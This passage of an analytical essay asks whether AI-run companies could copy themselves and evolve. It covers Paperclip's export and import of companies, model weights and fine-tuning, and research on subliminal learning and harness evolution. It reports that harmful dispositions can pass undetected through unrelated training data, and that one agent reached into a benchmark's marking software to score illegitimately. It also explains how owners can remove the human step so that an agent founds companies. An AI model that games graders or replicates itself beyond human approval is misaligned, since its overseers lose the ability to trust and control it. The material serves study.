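The company file holds the name, description and goals. Paperclip's *Back up and restore a company* also lists branding, the budget and the hiring policy, which determines whether the board must approve new agents.

Each agent has a file that lists its name, its title, the manager it reports to and the short names of its skills. The body of the file contains the agent's default instructions, so the sentence stating Alder's 30-dollar rule would be in the customer agent's file. The reporting lines form the organization chart, in which the CEO reports to nobody.

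Project files describe planned work, and task files describe single jobs and mark those that recur. Under the specification, projects "seed planned work, not represent runtime task state". If Alder's agents were halfway through finding a cheaper hinge supplier, Birch would receive the project's description and starter tasks, but no record of which suppliers Alder's agents had already ruled out.

The exporter copies a company's own skills whole into the folder, along with any scripts that belong to them. For a skill by an outside author, it by default writes only a link to one commit, a saved version in the author's repository. This is partly because exporters may include third-party content by default only when its licence clearly allows redistribution. The importing software fetches the linked version and, if the package includes a fingerprint, rejects the version if it doesn't match. Paperclip's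 *Company Commands* lists an option, off by default, that puts the full text of outside skills into the package.

The .paperclip.yaml file holds settings specific to Paperclip, including each agent's adapter, permissions, budgets, approval rules and the schedule of recurring tasks. The adapter settings can name a model, such as claude-opus-4-6 in the specification's example. The file also lists the passwords and keys the agents need, but not their values. Paperclip's *Secrets Commands* describes a command that prints this list, so the new owner can see which keys to obtain before running the company.

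Paperclip never exports the secrets themselves, file paths on a particular machine, internal database numbers or the history of past runs. Paperclip's *Export & Import* explains that most of these are left out because they would not be valid on another machine.

### The record in three groups

| Component | Group | What reaches the new company |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal, description and branding | Copied in full | The text, usually under a new company name |
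| Agents' roles, instructions and reporting lines | Copied in full | One file per agent |
| Projects and tasks | Copied in full, if selected | Descriptions and timetables, without progress |
| The company's own skills | Copied in full, if selected | Instructions and any scripts |
| Budgets, permissions, hiring and approval rules | Copied in full | Settings for the new owner to check |
| Skills by outside authors | Inherited by reference | A link to one fixed version |
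| AI model | Inherited by reference | A model name at most |
| Program that runs each agent | Inherited by reference | The name of an adapter type |
| Passwords and keys | Left behind | A list of the ones required |
| Machine paths and database numbers | Left behind | Nothing |
| Run history and state of running work | Left behind | Nothing |
| Notes that agents keep for themselves | Left behind | Nothing, unless somebody moves them into another file |
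| Contracts, bank accounts, owners' and lenders' claims | Left behind | Nothing, since the package has no file for them |

A link to a fixed version works almost like a copy. Alder and Birch start with the same text, and the fingerprint check catches any tampering on the way. The two skills can then drift apart because each company keeps its own installed version and updates it separately, as Paperclip's *Skills Reference* explains. The model name has no fingerprint and is often missing. Paperclip's *Company Creator*, a skill that agents use to write new company packages, includes an instruction to leave out the adapter settings unless the user or the job calls for a particular adapter. Paperclip then uses its default, so the new company's model is not inherited from the source.

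Some of what Birch has on its first day belongs to none of the three groups because it comes with Paperclip. Paperclip installs a set of its own skills in every company and gives every agent its basic working procedure, whatever the owner selects. Rule number one of that procedure is "never ask a human to do what an agent could do". Alder and Birch would share this rule with every other Paperclip company, so it is not evidence that one was copied from the other. Plugins, which add program code to the server, also belong to the server as a whole. If Alder's refund program were a plugin, Birch could use it on the same server but would lack it on another, even with an identical package.

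Packages by the same author can mislead an observer in the same way. Company Creator interviews the user, proposes a staff of typically three to five agents, and gives each one a standard set of working rules, such as starting on a task at once instead of stopping at a plan. Two companies it writes for two strangers will share those rules, though neither descends from the other.

### Checking the record against what happened

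The table shows what can be copied, but the exporter chooses what to include. By default, the command line exports only the company file and the agents. The web page in Paperclip's *Company Administration* starts with a wider selection, which includes all unarchived projects, all tasks, and all agents the company has not dismissed. The user can then untick any file. Two companies copied from Alder on the same afternoon could therefore differ because one owner used the web page and the other used the command line.

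A good record starts with the preview, which lists the files and any warnings without saving anything. The observer then imports the package, keeping both the package and the import report, which shows whether Paperclip created, updated or skipped each item. The observer exports Birch straight away and compares the export with the package line by line to see what the copying itself changed. This takes little effort because the files are plain text.

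Repeating the comparison on the day somebody uses Birch as the source for a third company gives r, the share that survived a whole generation. It is better to calculate r for each component than for the whole package. Suppose that after a year, 54 of Birch's 60 instructions still match Alder's, four of its five skills are still at the same version, and its owner has switched to another model. The instructions then have an r of 0.9, the skills 0.8, and the choice of model 0. An average over all 66 items would be about 0.88 and would hide the change of model, which might matter more than all the other edits together.

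The observer also has to record the date and the source, because the package preserves little of either. Exporters omit database numbers and timestamps but must keep the attribution of outside skills. As a result, it can be easier to tell from a package who wrote one of its skills than which running company the package came from.

### Whether memory travels

The package specification reserves file names for instructions, tasks, skills and supporting material, but none for the notes that agents accumulate. This omission matters because Paperclip's agents are meant to keep notes. Its bundled skills include one for file-based memory, with a store of facts, daily notes, a layer for tacit knowledge and a weekly summary. Birch's agents could use the same skill, but they would start with empty notes.

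Much of what a company learns may never reach a notes file. Paperclip instructs its agents to record their progress in comments, documents and finished work attached to tasks. Paperclip's *Importing and exporting*, a guide to an earlier version, lists task descriptions among the things an export can contain, but mentions neither the comments nor the documents. The documentation never explicitly says that exports leave out notes, so an observer should test this by putting an unusual sentence into an agent's notes, exporting everything, and searching the exported folder for it.

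Whether Birch inherits what Alder's agents have learned depends on which file it is written in. Alder's notes are not copied, so a note that buyers of a certain hinge usually need the left-hand version would not reach Birch. If an agent or the owner adds the same sentence to the customer agent's instructions, or to a skill that Alder maintains, every later copy will include it.

Another draft format includes and omits similar things. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a portable description for single agents. It is an individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and expires on 27 December 2026. An agent's file declares what kinds of memory it has, which database stores them, and how long entries last, but the definition does not include the entries themselves. The file also lists a preferred model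 and fallbacks, and the importing program may substitute an equivalent model.

Van Bussel's format has a second kind of document, a snapshot of an agent's state, for moving a running agent between platforms. The format also gives each agent an identifier that must stay the same through every export and import. This identifier would help someone trace descent, but a program that follows the draft would treat the copy and the original as one agent.

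### What happens on import

A package can create a new company or add to an existing one. Adding to an existing company can cause name clashes, since nearly every company has a CEO. By default, Paperclip renames the new item. The command line changes "ceo" to "ceo-2", while the web page puts the package's name in front. Users can also skip items whose names clash or replace the existing ones.

The import setting determines what the receiving company inherits. If Birch already has a customer agent and its owner imports Alder's with the "skip" setting, Birch keeps its own agent and receives nothing from Alder's, even though the package contained the full file. With "replace", Birch loses its own agent's instructions. With "rename", Birch has two customer agents with different refund rules, and its refund rate depends on which one gets the customers' letters. An imported agent can also end up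 with different skills. Its file refers to each skill by a short name, and the suggested procedure is to look for that name first in the package, then in any linked package, and finally in the receiving company's library. An agent that arrives without its "review" skill may therefore pick up a different skill that Birch also calls "review".

Imported agents arrive with their scheduled heartbeats switched off. Paperclip's instructions are to check each agent's adapter, set its budget, supply the missing keys and only then switch the heartbeats on. A sensible trial is to give one agent a tiny budget and a trivial task, and see whether it wakes and reports. According to the earlier guide, though, imported agents keep their settings for waking when they receive a task or when somebody calls them, so a new owner who wants nothing to happen before the review can also hold back the keys.

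Owners can use the same function for backups, and Paperclip's *Cloud Sync* describes a related way to push a company from a laptop to a hosted server. Restoring a failed company from last night's package moves the company, in Aunger's terms, but does not replicate it.

### The person in the copying cycle

Paperclip lets agents do much of the copying. A CEO agent may export its own company, and Paperclip suggests a nightly routine in which the agent does this and stores the package. The agent may also import a package into its own company without anyone watching, but Paperclip then blocks the "replace" setting because a mistaken import could destroy an agent's current instructions.

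Only a board member with administrator rights over the whole server can create a company. According to the backup guide, agents cannot, "even CEOs". The board member chooses the source company and the files, resolves name conflicts, supplies the keys and starts the heartbeats. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this person is a large part of the scaffolding.

The person who chooses which companies to copy can also edit the copy during the review before the heartbeats start. If Birch's owner lowers the 30-dollar limit to 20 while checking the instructions, the change happens in transmission, before Birch has served a customer. Each generation also takes an hour or an afternoon of somebody's attention, so companies will multiply far more slowly than the files could be copied.

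The human step is a rule about permissions, however, and owners can delegate it. Paperclip's *Companies* explains that in "local trusted mode", a setting for servers on one's own machine, every request counts as coming from the board. The import command has a switch that skips the confirmation, for use in scripts. Paperclip also supplies a skill for managing a company as a board member through chat, which includes creating companies and handling approvals. An owner who gave an agent this skill and a board member's credentials would remove the person from most of the cycle. The default protects against a CEO agent founding a subsidiary on its own initiative, but the owner can still let an agent found one.

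### The AI-run companies that exist

The best-known business in which an AI agent has made the daily decisions is Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened it in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money over roughly a month. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

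Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a procedure requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which helped little. A similar machine that Andon Labs ran in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did much worse, going more than $1,000 into the red after journalists talked it into giving goods away.

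The shop improved between the phases because people changed its model, tools and procedures. In the Price equation, all of that improvement counts as transmission and none as selection among companies. The New York and London branches belonged to the same operation, so opening them was growth. The newsroom machine comes closer to a copy, but Andon Labs set it up, much as a chain's head office opens an outlet. No AI-run shop founded another in any of these cases.

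Paperclip makes it possible to found a company this way, but provides no evidence that anyone has done so. Its GitHub page offers a repository of ready-made company templates, which shows that people write packages for others to import. The stars on the main program count people who took an interest in the software. Neither the templates nor the stars show how many companies people have set up from one that was already trading, how long the copies lasted, or whether any copy was itself copied. Evidence of a lineage would need to cover a chain of at least three running companies, including the package passed between each pair and each company's later results.

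## Model weights

Paperclip's packages may name an AI model, but they never include its weights. Yet the weights affect almost everything an agent does. Every letter that Alder's customer agent sends and every price that its pricing agent sets is computed from the same large collection of numbers. There is therefore a strong case that differences in weights change how companies fare, which is the last of the four questions, but there is little direct evidence. Anthropic's office shop improved with newer models, but it got better tools at the same time.

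The other three questions depend on who holds the file. A company can rent a model and send its requests to the developer's computers, or it can run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Here a company "owns" its weights if it has the file and may run, change and copy it, even if somebody else holds the copyright.

### Exact copies and the supply of variation

If Alder owns its weights, Birch can be set up by copying one file. The copy is exact, so r, the share of the original that survives copying, is 1 until somebody changes the file.

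Exact copying preserves whatever selection achieves. If ten companies each start with a different model, and in each generation every company with model A produces two new companies while every other company produces one, model A's share rises from 10% to 93% in seven generations. At an r of 0.5, the number of companies using A would never grow.

Exact copying also stops the process, because once nearly every company runs A, selection has almost no variation left to act on. The population ends up with the best of its ten original models and never gets a new one. Yudkowsky's machines with encrypted instructions had the same problem.

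### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

The obvious remedy is to allow some changes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a language model might reproduce with heritable variation. Some pass on a text, which Hintze calls a genome, and rebuild the weights from it by training.

| Way of reproducing | What the new model inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | What happened |
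|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | It replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a text in every generation | The text | Errors in writing the text out | Training a small model | Selection improved the copying; content that selection ignored drifted |
| Copying the weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | A file copy | Populations died out, stopped mutating, or improved a little and stalled |
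| Teaching | The text and part of the old model's knowledge | Errors in writing the text out | Billions of words of training data and days of computing | The text passed almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a set of training data | Changes to the training data | One round of further training | Hintze did not test it |

The experiments on retraining and on random changes used tiny models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). In the retraining experiment, Hintze deliberately started a population of 100 from a poor copier that made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Each model had a fixed amount of computing for its own training and for producing offspring, so models that copied accurately and with less computing left more descendants. Over 16 generations, average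 copy fidelity rose to 92%. The population nearly failed early on, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce in the first three generations after the start. Two mutations account for the recovery, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happens to content that selection ignores. One lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect which models reproduced. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines of text stating them had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Another lineage carried instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and the game score determined which model came next. This lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

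Random changes to the weights themselves worked much worse. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, using models with 10,761 weights that played the same game. Average scores among the working models rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damage to the models' ability to reproduce built up faster than selection removed it, which biologists call mutational meltdown. Twelve populations at that rate survived. In each, a change that switched off mutation arose independently, and models with that change took over because none of their offspring were damaged. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing in 80 further populations, all of them died out.

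The meltdown doesn't carry over directly to companies, because Hintze's models had to preserve their own ability to reproduce, whereas outside software copies Alder's weights and works just as well when the model performs badly. A company is more like the populations that stopped mutating. Most changes to the weights that have any effect do harm, so an owner whose model works well has good reason to leave them alone, and will then pass on exact copies.

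The teaching experiment used a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and is among the smallest pre-trained language models. Hintze trained a new model of the same design, starting from random numbers, on text that the old one had written. The new model learned to reproduce that text long before it acquired much of the old model's knowledge. After training on 2 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it had recovered only about a third of the old model's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. It kept more of the facts that the old model had been most confident in, and agreed with the old model most on the kind of text that the old model wrote unprompted.

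It is unclear whether more training would close the gap. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the old model's advantage, give or take nine points, but a straight line fits as well. Testing this would take a lot of computing time. The copy made with 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, and 100 copies made with 10 billion tokens each would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years. Hintze measured only one generation and expects each later one to lose more.

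### Fine-tuning and distillation

Hintze did not test copying the weights and then training the copy further, but this is the practical method for a company. Engineers call the further training fine-tuning. If Alder fine-tunes its model on a year of its best letters to customers, the weights shift towards Alder's manner, perhaps including its readiness to send cheap parts free. Birch can receive the altered weights as a file. If Birch's owner then trains the model on letters about garden machines and passes it on, the third company receives both sets of changes. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", because the copy inherits what the earlier model acquired.

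A common method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the inherited part separate from the new part. It freezes each original table of weights, W₀, and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/k) × B × A

B and A are two narrow tables, k is their shared width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, while its rank-8 correction holds 2 × 4,000 × 8, or 64,000, which is 0.4% as many. Alder could therefore give Birch a link to a public model and a small file containing everything Alder's training added.

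Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not its weights. One model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher, until it responds in a similar way. The trait passes from the teacher's weights to text and then into the student's weights, much as birdsong passes through the air in Godfrey-Smith's example. Hintze's teaching experiment was a distillation in which the student started from random weights. A student can also start as a copy of a trained model, which changes what it inherits.

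### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's traits even when the output has nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the original set-up in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The experimenters gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of one animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from an ordinary model. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student tended to name the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on computer code and written reasoning,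 and found that harmful dispositions could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

In these experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very much alike, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). One explanation, proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias. Related models would respond to such a shift in the same way. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

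The effect varies by model and by preference. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, students again took on some of their teachers' animal preferences, and some took on strong preferences for politicians. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, and nobody knows why. The training also made Qwen worse at answering in the requested form. In the animal experiments, the share of its answers that gave only an animal name, as requested, fell from about 99% to about 50%.

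Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. Without this training, the figure was 8.9%. They call the effect "fragile" for these reasons. It still matters for companies that fine-tune with LoRA.

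If Birch starts from the same base model as Alder and fine-tunes it on Alder's stock lists, which appear to contain only part numbers, Birch might acquire some of Alder's dispositions. An observer reading the lists would not find them. In the reproduction, a statistical test for distinguishing the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance. These experiments concern traits such as favourite animals, so it is an open question whether a business rule such as Alder's 30-dollar limit could transfer in the same way. A general tendency towards generosity seems more likely to transfer.

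### What survives many generations of training

Cloud and colleagues studied only one round of copying. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggests investigating whether such traits persist over several rounds, and Vo and colleagues have since followed one trait through ten rounds. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated, and then trained each later student on the previous student's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

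After the steep first loss, this gives an r of about 0.9 per generation. That figure may be too high, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for the large share of output that passed the filter. In another line, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so little of its output passed the filter, and the trait died out.

Vo and colleagues also measured the students' internal activity. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still leaned in the owl teachers' direction on every question. A company's weights can therefore carry a disposition that never appears in its conduct, as Hodgson and Knudsen said of unused habits. Anyone testing Birch for a trait of Alder's model should use Alder's system prompt as well as Birch's.

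Knowledge is harder to keep than a single preference, because much of it is rare. Researchers call the loss that follows when each generation trains on the previous one's output model collapse. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a simple version of it follows the same mathematics as genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with its own frequency pᵢ. A new model sees n samples of the old model's output and takes on the frequencies in that sample. He measures diversity as H = 1 − Σpᵢ², the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. After t generations, the expected diversity is

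H_t = H₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples, diversity falls by an average of only 0.5% a generation, but rare items can disappear quickly. An item with a frequency of one in a thousand has an 82% chance of being absent from the first 200 samples. A model trained on its own line's output cannot recover an item that the line has lost.

Adding real data helps preserve diversity, as immigration does in a small population. If each generation is also trained on m real samples, and these are a small minority of its data, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its real-world level. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of it and ten keep 95%, regardless of the amount of machine-written text. Preserving rare items takes far more real samples. If one letter in 10,000 to Alder concerns a recalled heating element, 10,000 real letters per generation give a 63% chance that at least one mentions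 it, and 30,000 give 95%. A line of companies that trains each new model on the old model's letters would therefore benefit from continuing to add letters from actual customers.

Some trained networks collapsed more slowly than this simple drift model predicts. An image generator collapsed faster, going from thirty varieties of output to one within fifteen generations, but with about 10% real data it kept all thirty.

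Engineers can also merge models by averaging their weights, so the new model has two or more parents. Gilestro compares this to sexual reproduction. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs dilutes each parent's strengths, but combining the outputs so that each parent keeps its strongest contribution preserves them. Merged specialist language models outperformed every parent, but models that had learned conflicting conventions could no longer merge. Several of Gilestro's other parallels with biology, such as the effect of who merges with whom, are supported only by simulation.

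### Family trees of open models

Open-weight models already form long lines of descent, many of them recorded. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Uploaders can state which model theirs came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own.

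Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptive data, such as licence, languages and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than randomly chosen pairs, as inheritance would predict. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If changes were random and independent, each offspring should be closer to its parent than to its siblings. The offspring must therefore have changed in the same direction, probably because people who fine-tune models want similar things and use similar software.

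Licences and tasks often changed between parent and offspring. The licence differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs and the task in 23%. If those rates held in every generation and no change reversed, half of the models would have lost the original licence after about four generations and the original task after fewer than three. The changes also ran in consistent directions. 84% of licence changes fit a single ranking of the 20 most common licences, which runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. Language support narrowed, usually to English, and documentation shrank by about half from parent to offspring.

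In the Price equation, changes like these belong to the transmission term, but they are a poor guide to r for the weights. Laufer and colleagues measured what uploaders wrote about their models, and an uploader can change a licence without altering the weights. A fine-tuned model might keep nearly all of its parent's behaviour even if its description were completely rewritten.

### A company that owns its weights

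If Alder and Birch run the same public model, a weights file copied from Alder's computers is indistinguishable from one that Birch's owner downloaded from the developer. Birch's weights can be traced to Alder by their content only if Alder altered them.

Model weights that pass unaltered from one company to another are replicators by Godfrey-Smith's definition. The new company receives a copy that survives intact and affects how well the company does. Any change to the weights would persist too, but none occurs, so selection among companies can spread a good model but cannot improve it.

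Fine-tuned weights pass all four tests and are the strongest case among the forms a model can take in a company. Copying preserves the base model exactly, training adds differences, and later copies keep them. This variation is expensive and hard to target, though. An owner can change one sentence in a prompt without changing the rest, but training a model to have one preference can disrupt its answers in general, as happened with Qwen's animal answers.

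Ownership can also come with conditions that apply to later recipients. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on the model or a derived version to include a copy of the agreement. If Alder has fine-tuned a Gemma model, Birch should receive the licence along with the weights. However, the family trees suggest that such terms are often lost when models are passed on.

### A company that rents its model

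A company that rents its model can pass on only the model's name. The weights have ancestors and successors, but the developer owns them all and decides what to train next and when to withdraw the old version. Alder is one of the developer's many customers, and its success might slightly influence those decisions.

Developers withdraw models often enough to matter within a few generations of companies. The notice periods below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's corresponding page, and Google's *Gemini deprecations*, which Google last updated in June 2026.

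| Developer | Minimum notice before retirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown set for 11 December |
| Google | Advance notice, with no fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released on 17 June 2025, shutdown no earlier than 16 October 2026 |

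OpenAI may retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons, and its schedule gives GPT-4.1 users three months' notice. Anthropic will not retire its newest models before a set date, about a year after release. Once it retires a model, requests to that model fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make old models public again someday, so a retired model's weights may survive for years while no company can use them.

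Suppose Alder began trading in October 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its owner copied it a year later to create Birch. Birch would inherit a model name that stopped working within two months. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but each owner can choose another model. A third company, copied from Birch in 2027, would inherit whichever model name Birch's owner had chosen.

Fine-tuning a rented model doesn't give the renter a lasting lineage either. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it retires the models they are based on, so Alder and every company copied from it would lose whatever Alder had added by training. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Since May 2026 it has refused new jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to create them.

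For a company that rents its model, the weights fail the first test, so the others hardly matter. The model's name can still be a replicator, since it has several variants and some effect on how the company does, but it lasts only until the developer retires the model or an owner picks another. Any more durable replicator has to be in files the company controls, such as prompts and tools, and changing the model can alter how well those files work.

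## Prompts, skills and tool code

Alder's owner controls three kinds of file that describe how its agents work: prompts, skills and tool code. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent opens for a particular kind of task, such as handling a complaint about a damaged parcel. Engineers use the word "harness" for everything outside the weights that shapes an agent's work.

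These files look more like Nelson and Winter's routines than the other five candidates do. They set out who does what, in which order and under which conditions. Birch gets complete copies, including small edits. If Alder's owner changes "30" to "35" in the prompt, Birch starts with 35, and so does every company copied from Birch until somebody edits the number again.

The files can also hold search routines, which modify other routines. For example, Alder's prompt might contain an instruction to read the week's complaints every Sunday and propose one change to the customer agent's instructions. Birch would then inherit both the rules and a way of improving them.

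### Evolving the harness around a fixed model

Several research groups have tested whether such edits can accumulate by holding the model fixed and letting a program propose, test and keep changes to the harness. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this at Salesforce with the company's own agent, Monet. Their program may edit the skill layer, which contains prompts, notes and written-up knowledge, and the code layer, which contains the tools and the loop that runs the agent.

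In each round, the program picks an existing version of the harness and proposes one addition, aimed at a task that the agent fails or solves only sometimes. It bases the proposal on the record of a failed run, on a stronger solver's successful run, or on a comparison of the agent's own passes and failures at the same task. It then runs the new version several times. For each task t, Δₜ is the new version's success rate minus that of the version it came from. Two sums decide whether the edit is eligible to stay:

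g = Σ Δₜ, which must be above zero

R = Σ max(−Δₜ, 0), which must not exceed a small tolerance δ

If an edit raises success on one task by 40 points and lowers it on another by 10, g is 30 and R is 10, so the edit is eligible when the tolerance is at least 10. An edit that gains 80 points on one task and loses 50 on another has the same g, but it fails because its R of 50 means it damages too much of what already worked. A second AI agent reads the evidence and makes the decision. Before a version can influence later rounds, the program tests it again on tasks that its line had already solved.

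The second test is there because agents' results vary from run to run, so a single lucky run can look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues, who found swings of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points when they repeated the same agent on the same software tasks.

DarwinX also keeps every version it has scored in an archive shaped like a family tree. A version that does worse overall may still solve a task that no other version solves. DarwinX can merge the edits of several such specialists, and it keeps the merged version only if that version solves every task that any of them solved.

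Zhang and colleagues tested the results on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking.

| Benchmark | Tasks used to evolve the harness | Tasks in the final test | Model | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 command-line tasks | The same 89 | GPT-5.5 | 75.5% to 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld | 94 command-line tasks | 41 others | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0% to 68.3% |
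| WebArena-Infinity | 300 invented web tasks | 1,260 others | GPT-5.5 | 43.5% to 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | None; the harness came from Terminal-Bench | 500 software repairs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2%, against 80.8% for a different harness |

The reported average gain is about 17 points, but most of it comes from the web tasks. The other three gains average about 6 points, and the TerminalWorld gain is only three more tasks out of 41, which could easily be chance. The web gain is large partly because Monet began as a coding agent and was poor at using a browser. It often got the right result illegitimately, such as by reaching into the marking software, and the researchers counted those runs as failures. Invalid runs fell from 293 to 17 as the harness evolved.

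On Terminal-Bench, the evolved harness contained seven skills that the original lacked. They make the agent list the requirements for the finished work, check the work against them, and fix any failures before handing it in. None adds subject knowledge. In a spare-parts company, a comparable skill would have the agent check a part number against the customer's appliance before sending the part. These skills are routines, and a program found them by trying edits and keeping the ones that worked.

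The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) goes further by having the agent edit its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the researchers used tests instead. They started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive of existing versions reads the records of its own attempts, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The model stays frozen, but the agent's prompts, tools and working procedure can all change.

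Here the rule for keeping a version is looser than in DarwinX. A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its predecessor. Every agent in the archive has some chance of producing the next version, and that chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working versions it has already produced. After 80 rounds, success had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are old, so the absolute scores are less informative than the gains.

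Two comparison runs show what produced the gains. In one, the researchers kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, and one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full run didn't have that problem, and the line that led to its best agent on SWE-bench passed through two versions that scored worse than their predecessors. In the other comparison run, the original agent did all the editing, and progress slowed after the early rounds. In the full run, agents that became better at coding also became better at editing agents, so in Nelson and Winter's terms the new versions inherited an improved search routine. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes this into account by choosing what to copy based on the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

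### Selection by benchmark and selection by the market

People chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for keeping edits in DarwinX, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as natural selection in the literal sense because no person picks the winners. No version earned money from customers or lost a customer. These experiments show that a harness carries heritable differences and that repeated selection can build on them, but not that competition between companies would do the same. A benchmark shows which of 89 tasks an edit helped or harmed, whereas Branwen argues that a bankruptcy gives one bit of feedback on everything a company did.

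An owner could run the same kind of search inside Alder by testing fifty versions of the customer agent's prompt on old letters every night and installing the best one. If Birch then received the improved prompt, the improvement would count in the transmission term of the Price equation.

The search also improves whatever the test measures, which may not be what the company needs. On TerminalWorld, the score on the training tasks used during the search rose from 50.5% to 100%, while success on the 41 unseen tasks reached only 68.3%. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyze this problem mathematically. Each member of a line chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. Action a is the right choice with probability p in each generation, and members that choose wrongly leave no offspring. The line grows fastest when f equals p. For any other f, it loses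 this much expected logarithmic growth in each generation:

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

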